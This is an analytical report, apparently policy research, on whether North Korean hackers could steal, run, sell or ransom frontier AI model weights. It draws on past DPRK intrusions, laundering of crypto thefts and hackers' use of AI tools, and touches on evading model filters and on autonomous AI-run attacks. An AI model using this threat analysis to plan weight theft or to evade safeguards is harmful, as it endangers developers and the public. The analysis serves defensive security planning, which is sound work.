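Stealing weights would be more like espionage than bank robbery, and North Korea has a long record of espionage, especially against South Korea. In 2017 a South Korean lawmaker revealed that North Korean hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including wartime plans, from the South's military network in 2016. In 2024 South Korean police announced that Lazarus had taken 1,014 gigabytes from the court system's network between January 2021 and February 2023. The police could identify the contents of only 4.7 gigabytes.

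North Korean hackers also regularly target weapons research. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel. They alleged that the group used ransomware against American hospitals and spent the proceeds on hacking defence companies and government agencies. The group took more than 30 gigabytes from one US defence contractor, including technical information on materials for military aircraft and satellites. The information was unclassified and much of it dated from 2010 or earlier, so it may have been of limited value despite its volume.

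Hackers also broke into South Korea's state nuclear research institute in 2021, and a lawmaker linked the attack to Kimsuky. Reuters reported in 2023 that North Korean hackers had even broken into a company in a friendly country, spending at least five months inside the systems of the Russian missile maker NPO Mashinostroyeniya. Reuters could not establish whether they took anything.

These cases are good evidence that North Korean hackers are patient, and they show that the hackers can move about a terabyte out of a network over a long period. That is roughly the size of a frontier model's weights. But the court system was an easier target than a leading AI company. The hackers also had two years, and each stolen document was useful on its own, whereas a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights for them to be useful.

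North Korean IT workers steal secrets as well as earning wages. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code repositories to their own accounts, and a few have used such material for extortion. The case closest to AI involved a defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment. According to US prosecutors, someone overseas who was part of an IT worker scheme got into the company's files in early 2024 and took technical data subject to arms export controls. Prosecutors did not mention model weights.

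### What the hackers want from AI companies

North Koreans have clearly shown interest in AI companies, but most of the evidence suggests that they were after wages or cryptocurrency.

Conant and Tilley tracked more than 130 identities they linked to the IT worker scheme. Up to mid-2025, these identities had more than 6,500 initial job interviews at over 5,000 companies, or about 50 each. Interviews at AI companies rose markedly from mid-2023. Okta counts both companies that specialise in AI and those that add it to their products, so the increase doesn't show that frontier developers were being approached. Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably applying opportunistically to the growing number of AI jobs. If they had been ordered to get into AI companies, applications elsewhere would probably have fallen, and Okta saw no sign of this.

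At most 10% of the applicants went on to a second interview, though Okta is less certain about what happened after the first. Okta sells products that check people's identities, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. But it believes the 130 identities are only a small sample of the total, and hiring even one such person is a problem for a company.

In November 2025 the security company Validin found another scheme, a fake job-application site that imitated the recruitment platform Lever. Lyngaas reports in *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* that the site advertised a made-up product manager job related to Claude, Anthropic's model. The hackers wanted long-term access to applicants' computers. Validin's chief executive, Kenneth Kinion, said that people secretly looking for a new job are less likely to report anything suspicious to their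 current employer. He didn't know of any victims.

Hackers who want money have reason to target job seekers, because an applicant may already work for a cryptocurrency company. Hackers who want model weights would have just as much reason, since they could wait for a successful applicant to start work at an AI company. The site also imitated cryptocurrency companies, and the researchers described its purpose as stealing both money and know-how, so we can't tell from the site which goal mattered more.

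The attack that came closest to a frontier developer was on Axios, an open-source tool that many programs use to communicate over the internet. In March 2026 hackers took over its lead maintainer's account and published versions containing malware, which stayed available for about three hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that steals for money. OpenAI later disclosed that an automated process for preparing its Mac apps had downloaded and run a tampered version. The company found no evidence that the hackers had taken user data or intellectual property.

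Axios has so many users that the hackers could not have aimed at OpenAI in particular. They probably meant to infect as many computers as they could and then look for cryptocurrency. The episode still matters for the first premise, because North Korean malware ran on a frontier developer's systems without anyone deceiving one of its employees. Getting from there to the weights would have taken much longer.

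*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group had misused its victims' AI coding assistants in several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

Two other incidents from 2026 that people sometimes add to this list don't belong on it. In March hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free package with about 95 million downloads a month that connects programs to AI models. Recorded Future attributes this to a group called TeamPCP, not to North Korea. In April a group of outsiders, who appeared to be hobbyists from the chat platform Discord, gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it for a limited set of partners. One member worked for an outside contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones.

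The Mythos group could use the model but never had its weights. The model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so the group could not remove its safeguards or keep using it after losing access. The incident is still a warning about contractors, because a company that shares a model with partners also has to trust their staff, and North Korea has spent years placing people in outsourcing firms.

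Recorded Future thinks North Korea would be satisfied if AI made its existing thefts 20% to 30% more productive. If so, it doesn't need weights, because access to any model of similar ability would be enough. This makes the second premise, that North Korea would choose to go after weights, less likely for now. But its IT workers and hackers already have the access and contacts they would need to look for weights, so Pyongyang could quickly redirect them.

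### Why a lab is harder to rob than an exchange

Hackers can take more than a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange in one approved transaction, but to steal a model's weights they would have to copy terabytes of data. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially. A company can slow the copying by limiting how much data leaves its weight servers. If the total were limited to one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take about twelve days. If the company noticed and stopped the copying after three days, the hackers would have about a quarter of the weights, which would be of little use.

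A lab can also tell a theft from normal business more easily than a crypto exchange can. An exchange sends money to strangers all day, so hackers can disguise a theft as an ordinary withdrawal, as they did at Bitget. An AI company rarely has a reason to send its weights to anyone outside. But it has to copy them between data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies, and keep them loaded on many machines to answer customers. Each copy is another place to attack, and a large transfer between two approved locations may look routine.

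Access is harder to restrict at an AI lab than at an exchange. An exchange can limit payment approval to a few people, but AI researchers work with models every day. Most of them don't need to be able to copy the weights, because a lab can let its staff use a model through software that never gives them the file. RAND considered this feasible in 2024, but it listed reducing the number of people with access to the weights among the urgent steps that companies had not fully taken.

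The thieves would have some advantages at a lab. The lab might never find out that someone had copied its model, and nobody could freeze a stolen model the way other companies froze much of the Binance money. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a known theft of weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

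Persistence may matter more than any single advantage. If each attempt on a lab had a 2% chance of success, roughly the rate at Binance, 50 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. If each attempt were ten times less likely to succeed, because weights are harder to take, the chance of at least one success would be about 10%. Both figures assume independent attempts, but in practice both the lab and the hackers would learn from each one.

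The first premise is therefore plausible but far from certain. A single North Korean attempt to steal weights would probably fail. If the leadership gave its best unit a year or more and the labs stayed near SL3, the unit would have a serious chance of success, perhaps better than even. That chance would shrink if the labs reached SL4, which RAND designed to withstand operations about as large as that unit could mount.

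## Could North Korea run a stolen model itself?

North Korea would need suitable computers to run a stolen frontier model, and the number would depend on how it used the model. Its own hackers and scientists could share one running copy. To sell the weights, it would need to run the model only long enough to convince a buyer that it works. Selling access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, would take enough computers to answer thousands of customers at once.

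### What running a large model takes

The main requirement for running a model is fast memory. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer has to read the weights again for every token. Reading them from an ordinary disk would be far too slow, so AI companies keep them in the fast memory attached to accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral has published, is a useful example because its size is public. It has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights fill 1,050 gigabytes. Rounding each number to 4 bits halves that to 525 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Dividing by the memory on one chip gives the smallest number of chips that can hold a copy:

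| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips at 8 bits | Chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (data centre) | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Nvidia H200 (data centre) | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (data centre) | 128 GB | 9 | 5 |
| Nvidia RTX 2070 (gaming card from 2018) | 8 GB | 132 | 66 |

Running the model also takes memory for a working record of each conversation. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 78 gigabytes for this at 8 bits. Manufacturers commonly sell accelerators in servers of eight, so one copy fits in a single server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in 2025, so the price would not stop them.

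A patient user may not even need accelerators. Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters, under 5%, for any one token. The computer must hold all the parameters in memory, because each token may need different ones, but at 8 bits per parameter it reads only about 49 gigabytes per token. A good ordinary server can read roughly 500 gigabytes a second from standard memory, so it could produce at most about ten tokens a second. That is around one person's reading speed, though the real figure would be lower.

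Serving many people is much harder. Suppose an eight-chip server produces 2,000 tokens a second and each user needs 20. The server can handle 100 people at once, so 5,000 people would need 50 servers with 400 accelerators. These speeds are illustrative, but at any speed, more users require more chips. Agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than a person chatting. North Korea could afford 400 accelerators, but it would have difficulty buying that many controlled chips unnoticed, powering them reliably and finding engineers to keep them running.

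OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed frontier models, so any figure is a guess. A model five times the size of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 38 H200s at 8 bits. That means five servers with fast connections between them, which is harder to engineer than a single machine but still a small installation.

A stolen closed model would also come without instructions for running it. Mistral publishes the details that other people's software needs to run its models, and free serving programs support many open-weight models. The thief of a closed model would need either the developer's code for running it or engineers who could work out the model's design from the weights. RAND's researchers treat weights as the main target, but a North Korean team would probably want to steal some code as well.

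### Computing and AI research in North Korea

North Korea has taken AI seriously for over a decade, but it has published little research. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces an official AI research institute back to 2013 and a high-technology centre at Kim Il Sung University, the country's leading university, to 2014. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 publications from 2017 to 2023, which ranked the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, and paper counts are a poor measure of skill, but the figure doesn't suggest that many people there have worked with big models.

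In October 2026 the university and a smartphone company showed the country's first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an exhibition in Pyongyang. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A separate program first sorts the questions, probably to screen out forbidden ones, and an on-screen warning tells users not to ask about politics. 38 North, as quoted in New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, thinks the chatbot probably runs on a closed internal network and that the developers adapted a foreign open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* is more cautious about the model's origin, because the broadcast about the chatbot did not reveal whether the developers trained a model, adapted one or only wrote instructions for an existing one. 38 North also noted that North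 Korea has no large data centres, which could make it harder to use the most advanced models.

Little is known about North Korea's chips. In November 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) reported that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia graphics cards, in breach of US sanctions, to study face recognition, object tracking and speech. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* identifies the card as the "RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so this is probably an error for the RTX 2070. One of these cards is enough for respectable work on face recognition, but running a trillion-parameter model on 66 of them would be very impractical.

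Russia could provide North Korea with expertise more easily than with chips. In The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the university's AI institute, describes sending students and researchers to Russia but acknowledges that sanctions remain a major barrier. In RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*, Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, doubted that Russia could supply high-performance chips, since it depends on imports itself. North Korea reportedly has three semiconductor plants, but they make parts for mobile phones.

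China is the likelier source of accelerators, because it makes its own and many North Korean IT workers already live there. The model might never need to enter North Korea. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* reports that a 38 North author pointed out that the country can get around its lack of hardware by renting computing from cloud companies, and called on those companies to check their customers more carefully. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight accelerators running all year would cost about $210,000. North Korean workers who get hired by American companies under false names could probably open cloud accounts under them too. But the stolen weights would then be on someone else's computers, where the owner or a government could find them.

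Running a single copy therefore looks well within North Korea's reach, even though it has no significant data centre. On the assumptions above, one eight-chip server would be enough for its best hackers. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at TRM Labs, thinks that only about 20 core people carry out the cyber operations, out of several hundred under the Reconnaissance General Bureau (interview summarised in HeadTopics, *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태*). Outside estimates of the whole hacking force are far higher, but they count many more kinds of staff.

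### How North Korean hackers already use AI

Some North Korean hackers already run models on their own machines. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, the espionage group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the group had collected an AI coding tool, speech-to-text software and components for building models into its own programs. The group was adapting existing models, and Genians saw no sign that it was training new ones.

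The setup included document search, which finds relevant passages in a collection of files and gives them to the model. This would help spies who have stolen more documents than they can read. The setup also keeps their questions away from foreign companies, which can log them and close accounts. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the findings. Even if they are right, they show only basic competence. Programs like Ollama make it easy to run a modest model on one computer, but splitting a trillion-parameter model over a rack of accelerators takes more skill.

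*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), a study for the security company Expel, gives the most detailed account of AI in North Korean theft. It covers a group it calls HexagonalRodent, which approaches software developers with the usual fake job offer and infected coding test. The group used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI coding tool, to write malware, and AI tools to build websites for fake companies and create portraits of their executives. Some members asked American AI models to check their tests for hidden malware, probably because job seekers had begun using such models to detect it.

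The hackers left a database exposed, which let Expel see inside the operation. It held 31 campaign codes in six teams, so the group may have had about 31 operators. In the first three months of 2026 they collected data on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million. Hutchins could not establish how much of this the group took, because physical security keys protected many of the wallets, though reports sometimes give the full amount as stolen. He traced money from at least 13 wallets to a known North Korean address.

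Hutchins had previously argued that AI would do little to lower the skill needed to write malware, because models tend to reproduce well-known techniques that security software already recognises. HexagonalRodent partly changed his mind. Its malware was neither new nor good at hiding, but many victims had no security software on their personal computers. Even on some company machines, leading security products initially missed it, apparently because it looked like a developer's ordinary code. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) reports that he told *Wired* that few of North Korea's many IT workers are highly skilled, and that AI lets the weaker ones run successful campaigns.

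OpenAI played down its part, telling Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT, mostly for questions that also have legitimate purposes, and that its models had refused or redirected the more obviously malicious requests. Cursor blocked the user, but neither company's response seems to have stopped the group.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, gives the broadest view. It ranks eight North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. Three used AI throughout their work, including Jade Sleet, Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor. Four were one stage below, and none was still only experimenting. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes one campaign behind this judgement. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as a blockchain company to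 approach people in cybersecurity, AI and recruitment, then did the same with two more invented companies. Another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 PDF files as bait, sometimes dozens within minutes.

Microsoft infers AI use partly from this speed, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. It also concludes that people still direct the operations. Its lowest-ranked group, Emerald Sleet, overlaps with Kimsuky, which doesn't fit well with the Genians report. Perhaps Microsoft can't see models running offline, or Genians found the work of one unusually keen team.

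Two of the eight groups have also adopted ARTEX, a free tool that appeared in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the break-in. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes an attack, which Microsoft did not attribute to North Korea, in which an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to taking data in five minutes. But ARTEX is conspicuous, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that agentic tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed". That trade-off suits hackers who attack thousands of poorly guarded targets much better than a team that needs to spend weeks unnoticed inside one company.

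### The dispute over AI in the Binance theft

The largest theft so far should be the best evidence of how much AI helps, but the experts who have discussed it disagree, partly because they are describing different stages of the theft.

The hackers used Binance's own AI tool once they were inside the exchange (The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026)). That shows the danger of giving an AI tool wide access inside a company, but it doesn't show that the hackers brought any AI of their own. They would not have needed a stolen model for this.

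Outside experts were split on whether AI helped with the planning. The day after the theft, before Binance had published its findings, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National that there was no sign of it (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Three days later, experts interviewed by Bloomberg suspected that the hackers had used AI to research targets and trick employees, because recent attacks had become so complex and precise. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, stresses that nobody had confirmed this assessment. Microsoft's report came out on the day of the theft, so its evidence concerns earlier campaigns. It makes AI use by TraderTraitor likely in general but can't show what happened at Binance.

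The laundering left more evidence, because the transactions are public. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that Chainalysis saw thousands of them in a short time and concluded that the hackers were using automation. Elliptic agreed about the automation but found no sign that an AI agent was making decisions. According to COINTURK's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*, Elliptic reasoned that an agent would probably have reacted to a failed transaction by trying another route. The hackers' software kept resending the same transaction, which looks more like a script that people wrote and supervised. Elliptic could not tell who or what had chosen the roughly 20 services that the money passed through.

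INSS made much more of that uncertainty, suggesting in a report of 16 November that AI may have taken the leading role in the theft and laundering. It cited Microsoft's ranking and Elliptic's open question about the choice of services (HeadTopics' *바이낸스 해킹 주범 북한, AI 해킹 기술 '정착' 단계 진입*). That question is weak support, especially since Elliptic's evidence points against a leading role for AI. However, Elliptic's test can't detect whether AI helped write the scripts. Most likely, TraderTraitor used AI somewhere in its preparation, as it does in most of its work, and people made the important decisions.

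### Would better thefts be reason enough to steal a model?

The simplest motive for stealing weights is to get more out of the thefts that North Korea already commits. Finding a target, building a false identity, writing malware and moving through a company's systems all take a lot of skilled work, and a better model could speed up each step. Chainalysis attributes $2.02 billion in thefts to North Korea in 2025. If a model increased that whole amount by the 20% to 30% that Recorded Future suggests, the gain would be about $400 million to $600 million a year. RAND puts the budget for an operation by a leading state hacking group at no more than $10 million, and a server to run the model would add little to that. On these numbers, the theft would be worthwhile even if North Korea never sold the model.

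This calculation overstates the gain because it compares a stolen model with no model at all. North Korean hackers already use ChatGPT, Cursor and open-weight models, which presumably give them much of that gain, so the stolen model is worth only what it adds to these. If it raised takings by a further five percentage points, it would bring in about $100 million a year, but the advantage would not last. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) puts open-weight models only seven months behind closed ones at running complex attacks. Over seven months, the advantage would be worth roughly $60 million. That still exceeds RAND's budget, but a planner would also have to allow for the good chance that the operation fails.

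Even $60 million is probably too high, because it assumes that AI increases all of North Korea's takings by the same proportion. The clearest benefits so far have gone to groups like HexagonalRodent, which make little money by North Korean standards. If HexagonalRodent had emptied every wallet it found, and kept up that pace all year, it would have taken $48 million, and a 25% increase would add $12 million. Most of the money comes from a few very large thefts that depend on winning one engineer's trust and then waiting. A better model might help thieves find such an engineer, but nobody has shown that it would make the engineer more likely to run a malicious file.

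Stealing a model would also take people away from stealing money. If Carlsen is right that the core group has about 20 people, a year spent on an AI company could mean missing out on another theft like Bybit. His estimate is rough, but the tradeoff would remain even if the group were several times larger, because few people can do either job.

The one real advantage of a stolen frontier model over anything North Korea can download or subscribe to would be hacking ability without refusals or account monitoring. According to Microsoft's annual security report, no model before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos had shown that it might run a complex attack by itself. In a test, they took full control of a simulated company network with no defenders in 32 steps. Such a model could also look for unknown software flaws, which Microsoft thinks well-funded attackers may be able to stockpile.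 With a seven-month lead, North Korea could find some of them before the software makers did. This is a better reason to steal a model than faster phishing, and it would grow stronger if open-weight models fell further behind. Carlsen expects the opposite and worries that Chinese open models, trained on the output of the leading laboratories' systems, will spread similar abilities to everyone.

North Korea's scientists would also have uses for a strong model. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025) quotes a South Korean professor, Park Min-ju, who thinks that trainee hackers and elite technical staff very probably use ChatGPT under restrictions and surveillance. A weapons engineer could not safely type secret work into an American company's website. A stolen model on a closed network would solve that problem, but so would an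 open-weight model, which Pyongyang can download without risking its best hackers.

North Korea therefore has a real motive to steal a model for its own use, but a fairly weak one for now. If it did so, it would also have a reason to keep the model to itself. Other criminals could use the same weights to rob the same exchanges, and every copy that leaves the country makes it more likely that the developer will learn of the theft and fix the flaws the model has found.

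## What stolen weights could earn, compared with stolen money

Whether North Korea would steal a model to sell it depends on what buyers would pay and whether the same hackers could earn more by robbing another cryptocurrency exchange. The hackers can't spend most of what they take from an exchange until it has passed through a long chain of services and middlemen, so these thefts may be less profitable than they look.

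### From stolen coins to usable money

North Korean hackers usually take about 45 days to launder stolen cryptocurrency, according to Chainalysis figures in The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked Hackers Steal $2.02 Billion in 2025, Leading Global Crypto Theft* (2025). In the first five days they move the coins away from the addresses that received them. From day 6 to day 10 they spread the coins across exchanges, bridges and services that hide where money came from. Between days 20 and 45 they turn them into ordinary currency.

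Speed matters most at the start, because some coins are easier to freeze than others. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises that it will always be worth one dollar, and the issuer can disable any token it has issued. Nobody can do that to bitcoin or to ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so thieves rush to swap stablecoins for one of them, and the rush costs money. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) reports one analyst's count that the hackers lost about $22 million, or 9%, of the $242 million they moved to Tron, another blockchain, in two days. The money went to fees, price changes and slippage (the worse price a trader gets when a large order moves the market).

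The next step is mixing. In a coinjoin, many people put bitcoin into one transaction and take the same amounts out again, so the public ledger no longer shows whose coins went where. Tornado Cash does something similar for ether. A mixer hides a thief's money among other people's, so it works badly when the thief's share is very large.

At some point professional launderers take over the stolen funds. Barnhart thinks TraderTraitor hands them over almost at once. He told Greig that the hackers get a lump sum or a percentage in return, and that the launderers then bear the risk that the funds are frozen. If he is right, North Korea gets paid early and accepts less than the full value, though nobody has published how much less.

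The last step usually involves over-the-counter (OTC) brokers, who buy coins directly from a seller instead of through an exchange. They can do this on a large scale because people want the coins to get round China's limits on sending money abroad. A rich person can pay a broker yuan inside China and receive cryptocurrency that is easy to move out of the country, and the broker can then use the yuan to pay whoever sold the coins. Jacobs reports in *Crypto laundering surged to $82 billion last year* that Chinese-language laundering networks handled about $16.1 billion through this and other methods in 2025. Many of their brokers advertise on "guarantee platforms" such as Huione and Xinbi, which hold one side's payment until the other side has delivered.

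North Korean hackers usually move money in amounts of about $500,000, while other thieves prefer $1 million to $10 million, according to The Record. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and IT work. The Korea Daily's *North Korea used Cambodian platform to launder $2.84B in cryptocurrency* describes China's UnionPay card system as a key channel. North Korean officials have also used stablecoins directly, without converting them to cash, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in ammunition.

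### What has happened to the Binance money

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 put more money into this system than it had ever handled. The exchange puts its loss at $6.34 billion, and Elliptic puts it at $6.43 billion. Stablecoins made up 54% of the loss. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, says in Boursorama's *Hack de Binance* that issuers began freezing the stablecoins less than an hour after the withdrawals started. The hackers still swapped about $786 million of them before issuers could freeze them, according to Voice of America.

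By 9 November, issuers and governments had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, or 44% of the loot, compared with about 3% after the Bybit theft. They responded faster this time, but most of the difference is probably because the Bybit loot was nearly all ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. A thief who has learned from the Binance theft would take fewer stablecoins or swap them sooner.

North Korea has probably lost the frozen money for good. On 23 November the US Justice Department asked a court for $1.1 billion in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle (The Korea Times, *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency stolen*, 2026). Issuers had already frozen these tokens, so the $2.85 billion includes them. If the court agrees, Circle will issue the same amount in new tokens and send it to the US authorities, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in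 Binance hack*. Binance also has a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi (Jeong, *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*).

The rest has moved in bursts. By 9 November the launderers had used more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains, but about $3 billion was still at addresses linked to the theft, and the nine largest ether wallets had not moved. Elliptic thought the launderers had probably turned a negligible amount into cash. Around the time of the court filing two weeks later, it estimated that linked wallets held about $2.35 billion. The amount sent through coinjoins rose from about $10 million on 9 November to $342 million by the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. More than $600 million had passed through THORChain, which swaps coins between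 blockchains without checking who its users are, although that figure may count some money twice.

On 31 October, the FBI asked the people who run THORChain's computers to block the hackers. One of THORChain's founders would not commit to doing so. An accident did stop the hackers for a while. A fault on the Ethereum network made THORChain refund a deposit twice, which triggered an emergency pause on most of its connections.

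Jardine thinks the hackers have more money than their usual channels can absorb. A rough calculation supports him. The Chinese-language networks handled about $44 million a day in 2025, so the $3.6 billion that nobody has frozen equals about 81 days of their total volume. If North Korea's money made up a tenth of their business, it would take more than two years to clear.

The Bybit theft is the best guide to how such a process ends. The hackers swapped 499,000 stolen ether in only ten days, but cashing out took months. Segye Ilbo's *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루* reports that an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced about $900 million, believed to be from Bybit, to five accounts at the crypto exchange Binance. The consortium could not establish who owned the accounts.

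The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concluded that all the money stolen from Bybit had become ordinary currency by September 2025, but Jardine said in November 2026 that the launderers had not quite finished. Both could be right if North Korea sold the coins to launderers, because it may have been paid long before they got rid of the last of them.

Nobody outside the operation knows how much North Korea will keep from the Binance theft. Assuming fees and launderers take a quarter of the unfrozen money, North Korea would keep about $2.7 billion. Even if they took much more, the remainder would be hard to match with earnings from a stolen model.

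### Why weights are harder to sell than coins

Stolen goods are easy to sell when buyers can see what they are worth, only one person can own them, they are hard to connect to the crime, and they keep their value until the thief finds a buyer. Model weights do worse than cryptocurrency on most of these counts.

| | Stolen coins | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Public at every moment | None; each sale is a negotiation |
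| Proof that they are genuine | The blockchain shows the balance | The buyer has to see the model run |
| Ownership | Only one holder can spend a coin | The seller and every buyer keep a full copy |
| Tracing | Anyone can follow them on a public ledger | Hard to follow, but the developer may recognise the model in use |
| Seizure | Issuers can freeze stablecoins | Nobody can disable a copy |
| Value over time | Follows the market | Falls as free models improve |

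A seller of stolen weights would have trouble proving that they are genuine. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. The seller could let the buyer question the model over the internet, but a swindler without the weights could forward the questions to the developer's paid service and send back the answers. The buyer could ask for things that the public product refuses, though a swindler who had found a way past its filters might pass that test too. The safest test would be to run the files on a machine that neither side controls alone, while a guarantee platform holds the money. That is possible, but it would take time and technical people on both sides, and more people would learn of the theft.

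Copying does more damage to the price. Suppose North Korea finds ten buyers, each willing to pay $10 million. The first buyer could earn its money back by offering the model to the other nine for $5 million each. Buyers can foresee this, so none has a good reason to pay the full price. North Korea could promise to sell only once, but no buyer could check. It would do better with a customer that has its own reasons to keep the weights secret, which is more likely to be a government than a criminal group.

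A stolen model's advantage over free open-weight models would also shrink as quickly for a buyer as for North Korea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in December 2025. These estimates are based on different models and tests, and Microsoft's figure of seven months for complex cyberattacks falls within their range.

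A simple formula captures how much the lag matters to a seller:

$$V = v \times (L - s)$$

Here $v$ is what the advantage is worth to the buyer each month, $L$ is the lag in months, and $s$ is the number of months between the model's release and the sale. Suppose the advantage is worth $10 million a month and the thieves need four months to steal the model and find a buyer. The weights would sell for at most $30 million if the lag were seven months, but would be worthless if it were three, because a free model would have caught up before the sale.

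The formula underestimates what stolen weights could earn in some cases. A thief who took a model before its release would have more time to sell it. The lag can also be much longer in a particular field than it is on average, and developers of open-weight models may tune them to do well on the tests that researchers use, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. The lag could also grow, for example if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Stolen weights would be worth most if the model had a dangerous capability that no open-weight developer was willing to release, and the buyers who cared about that capability would be the most worrying ones.

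### Extorting the developer

The developer is the only buyer that needs almost no proof that the weights are genuine, because it can recognise them from a small sample. It also has the most to lose.

North Koreans have demanded money before to keep stolen data private. In 2016 South Korean police blamed North Korean hackers for stealing the personal details of about ten million customers of Interpark, an online shop, and demanding 3 billion won (about $2.6 million) in bitcoin. In 2024 the security company Secureworks described a North Korean IT worker who began copying his employer's files soon after he started. When the company dismissed him for poor work, he demanded a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency not to release them.

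A frontier developer could afford far more than these victims. The largest ransom that researchers knew of by 2024 was the $75 million a large company paid to a criminal group called Dark Angels. Even that is about 1% of what the hackers took from Binance.

A developer that paid a ransom for its stolen weights would gain little, since the thief could keep a copy whatever it promised. Paying would also be illegal, because US sanctions forbid payments to North Korea's government. The US Treasury warned in 2020 that companies paying ransoms could face penalties even if they didn't know who was receiving the money. North Korea could pretend to be an ordinary criminal gang, but the FBI publicly blamed it for the Binance theft within two days. A developer that called the FBI would have a good chance of finding out who was demanding the ransom.

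Extortion therefore looks like a poor way to earn money from weights, but a dangerous one. An extortionist whose victim refuses to pay has to carry out the threat or lose credibility, and here the threat would be to publish the model. North Korea has published a company's stolen files before. In 2014, its hackers asked Sony Pictures for money, then released the company's emails and several unreleased films. Their main motive seems to have been political, because Sony was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. If North Korea published a frontier model, someone planning a mass-casualty attack could get the weights without buying them.

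### Selling to a government or a company

A government could use stolen weights within its own agencies and hide them from everyone else. It may also have chips, engineers and money. Companies are worse customers, because by selling products based on a stolen model they would risk exposure and lawsuits wherever they did business.

North Korea has sold software to foreign customers, but there seems to be no public case of it selling stolen software to a foreign government. In 2018, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California found North Korean companies selling facial recognition and encryption products abroad while hiding their origin, so customers may not have known they were buying from North Korea. Collecting payment would be the easy part of selling stolen weights, since North Korea already accepts cryptocurrency in arms deals.

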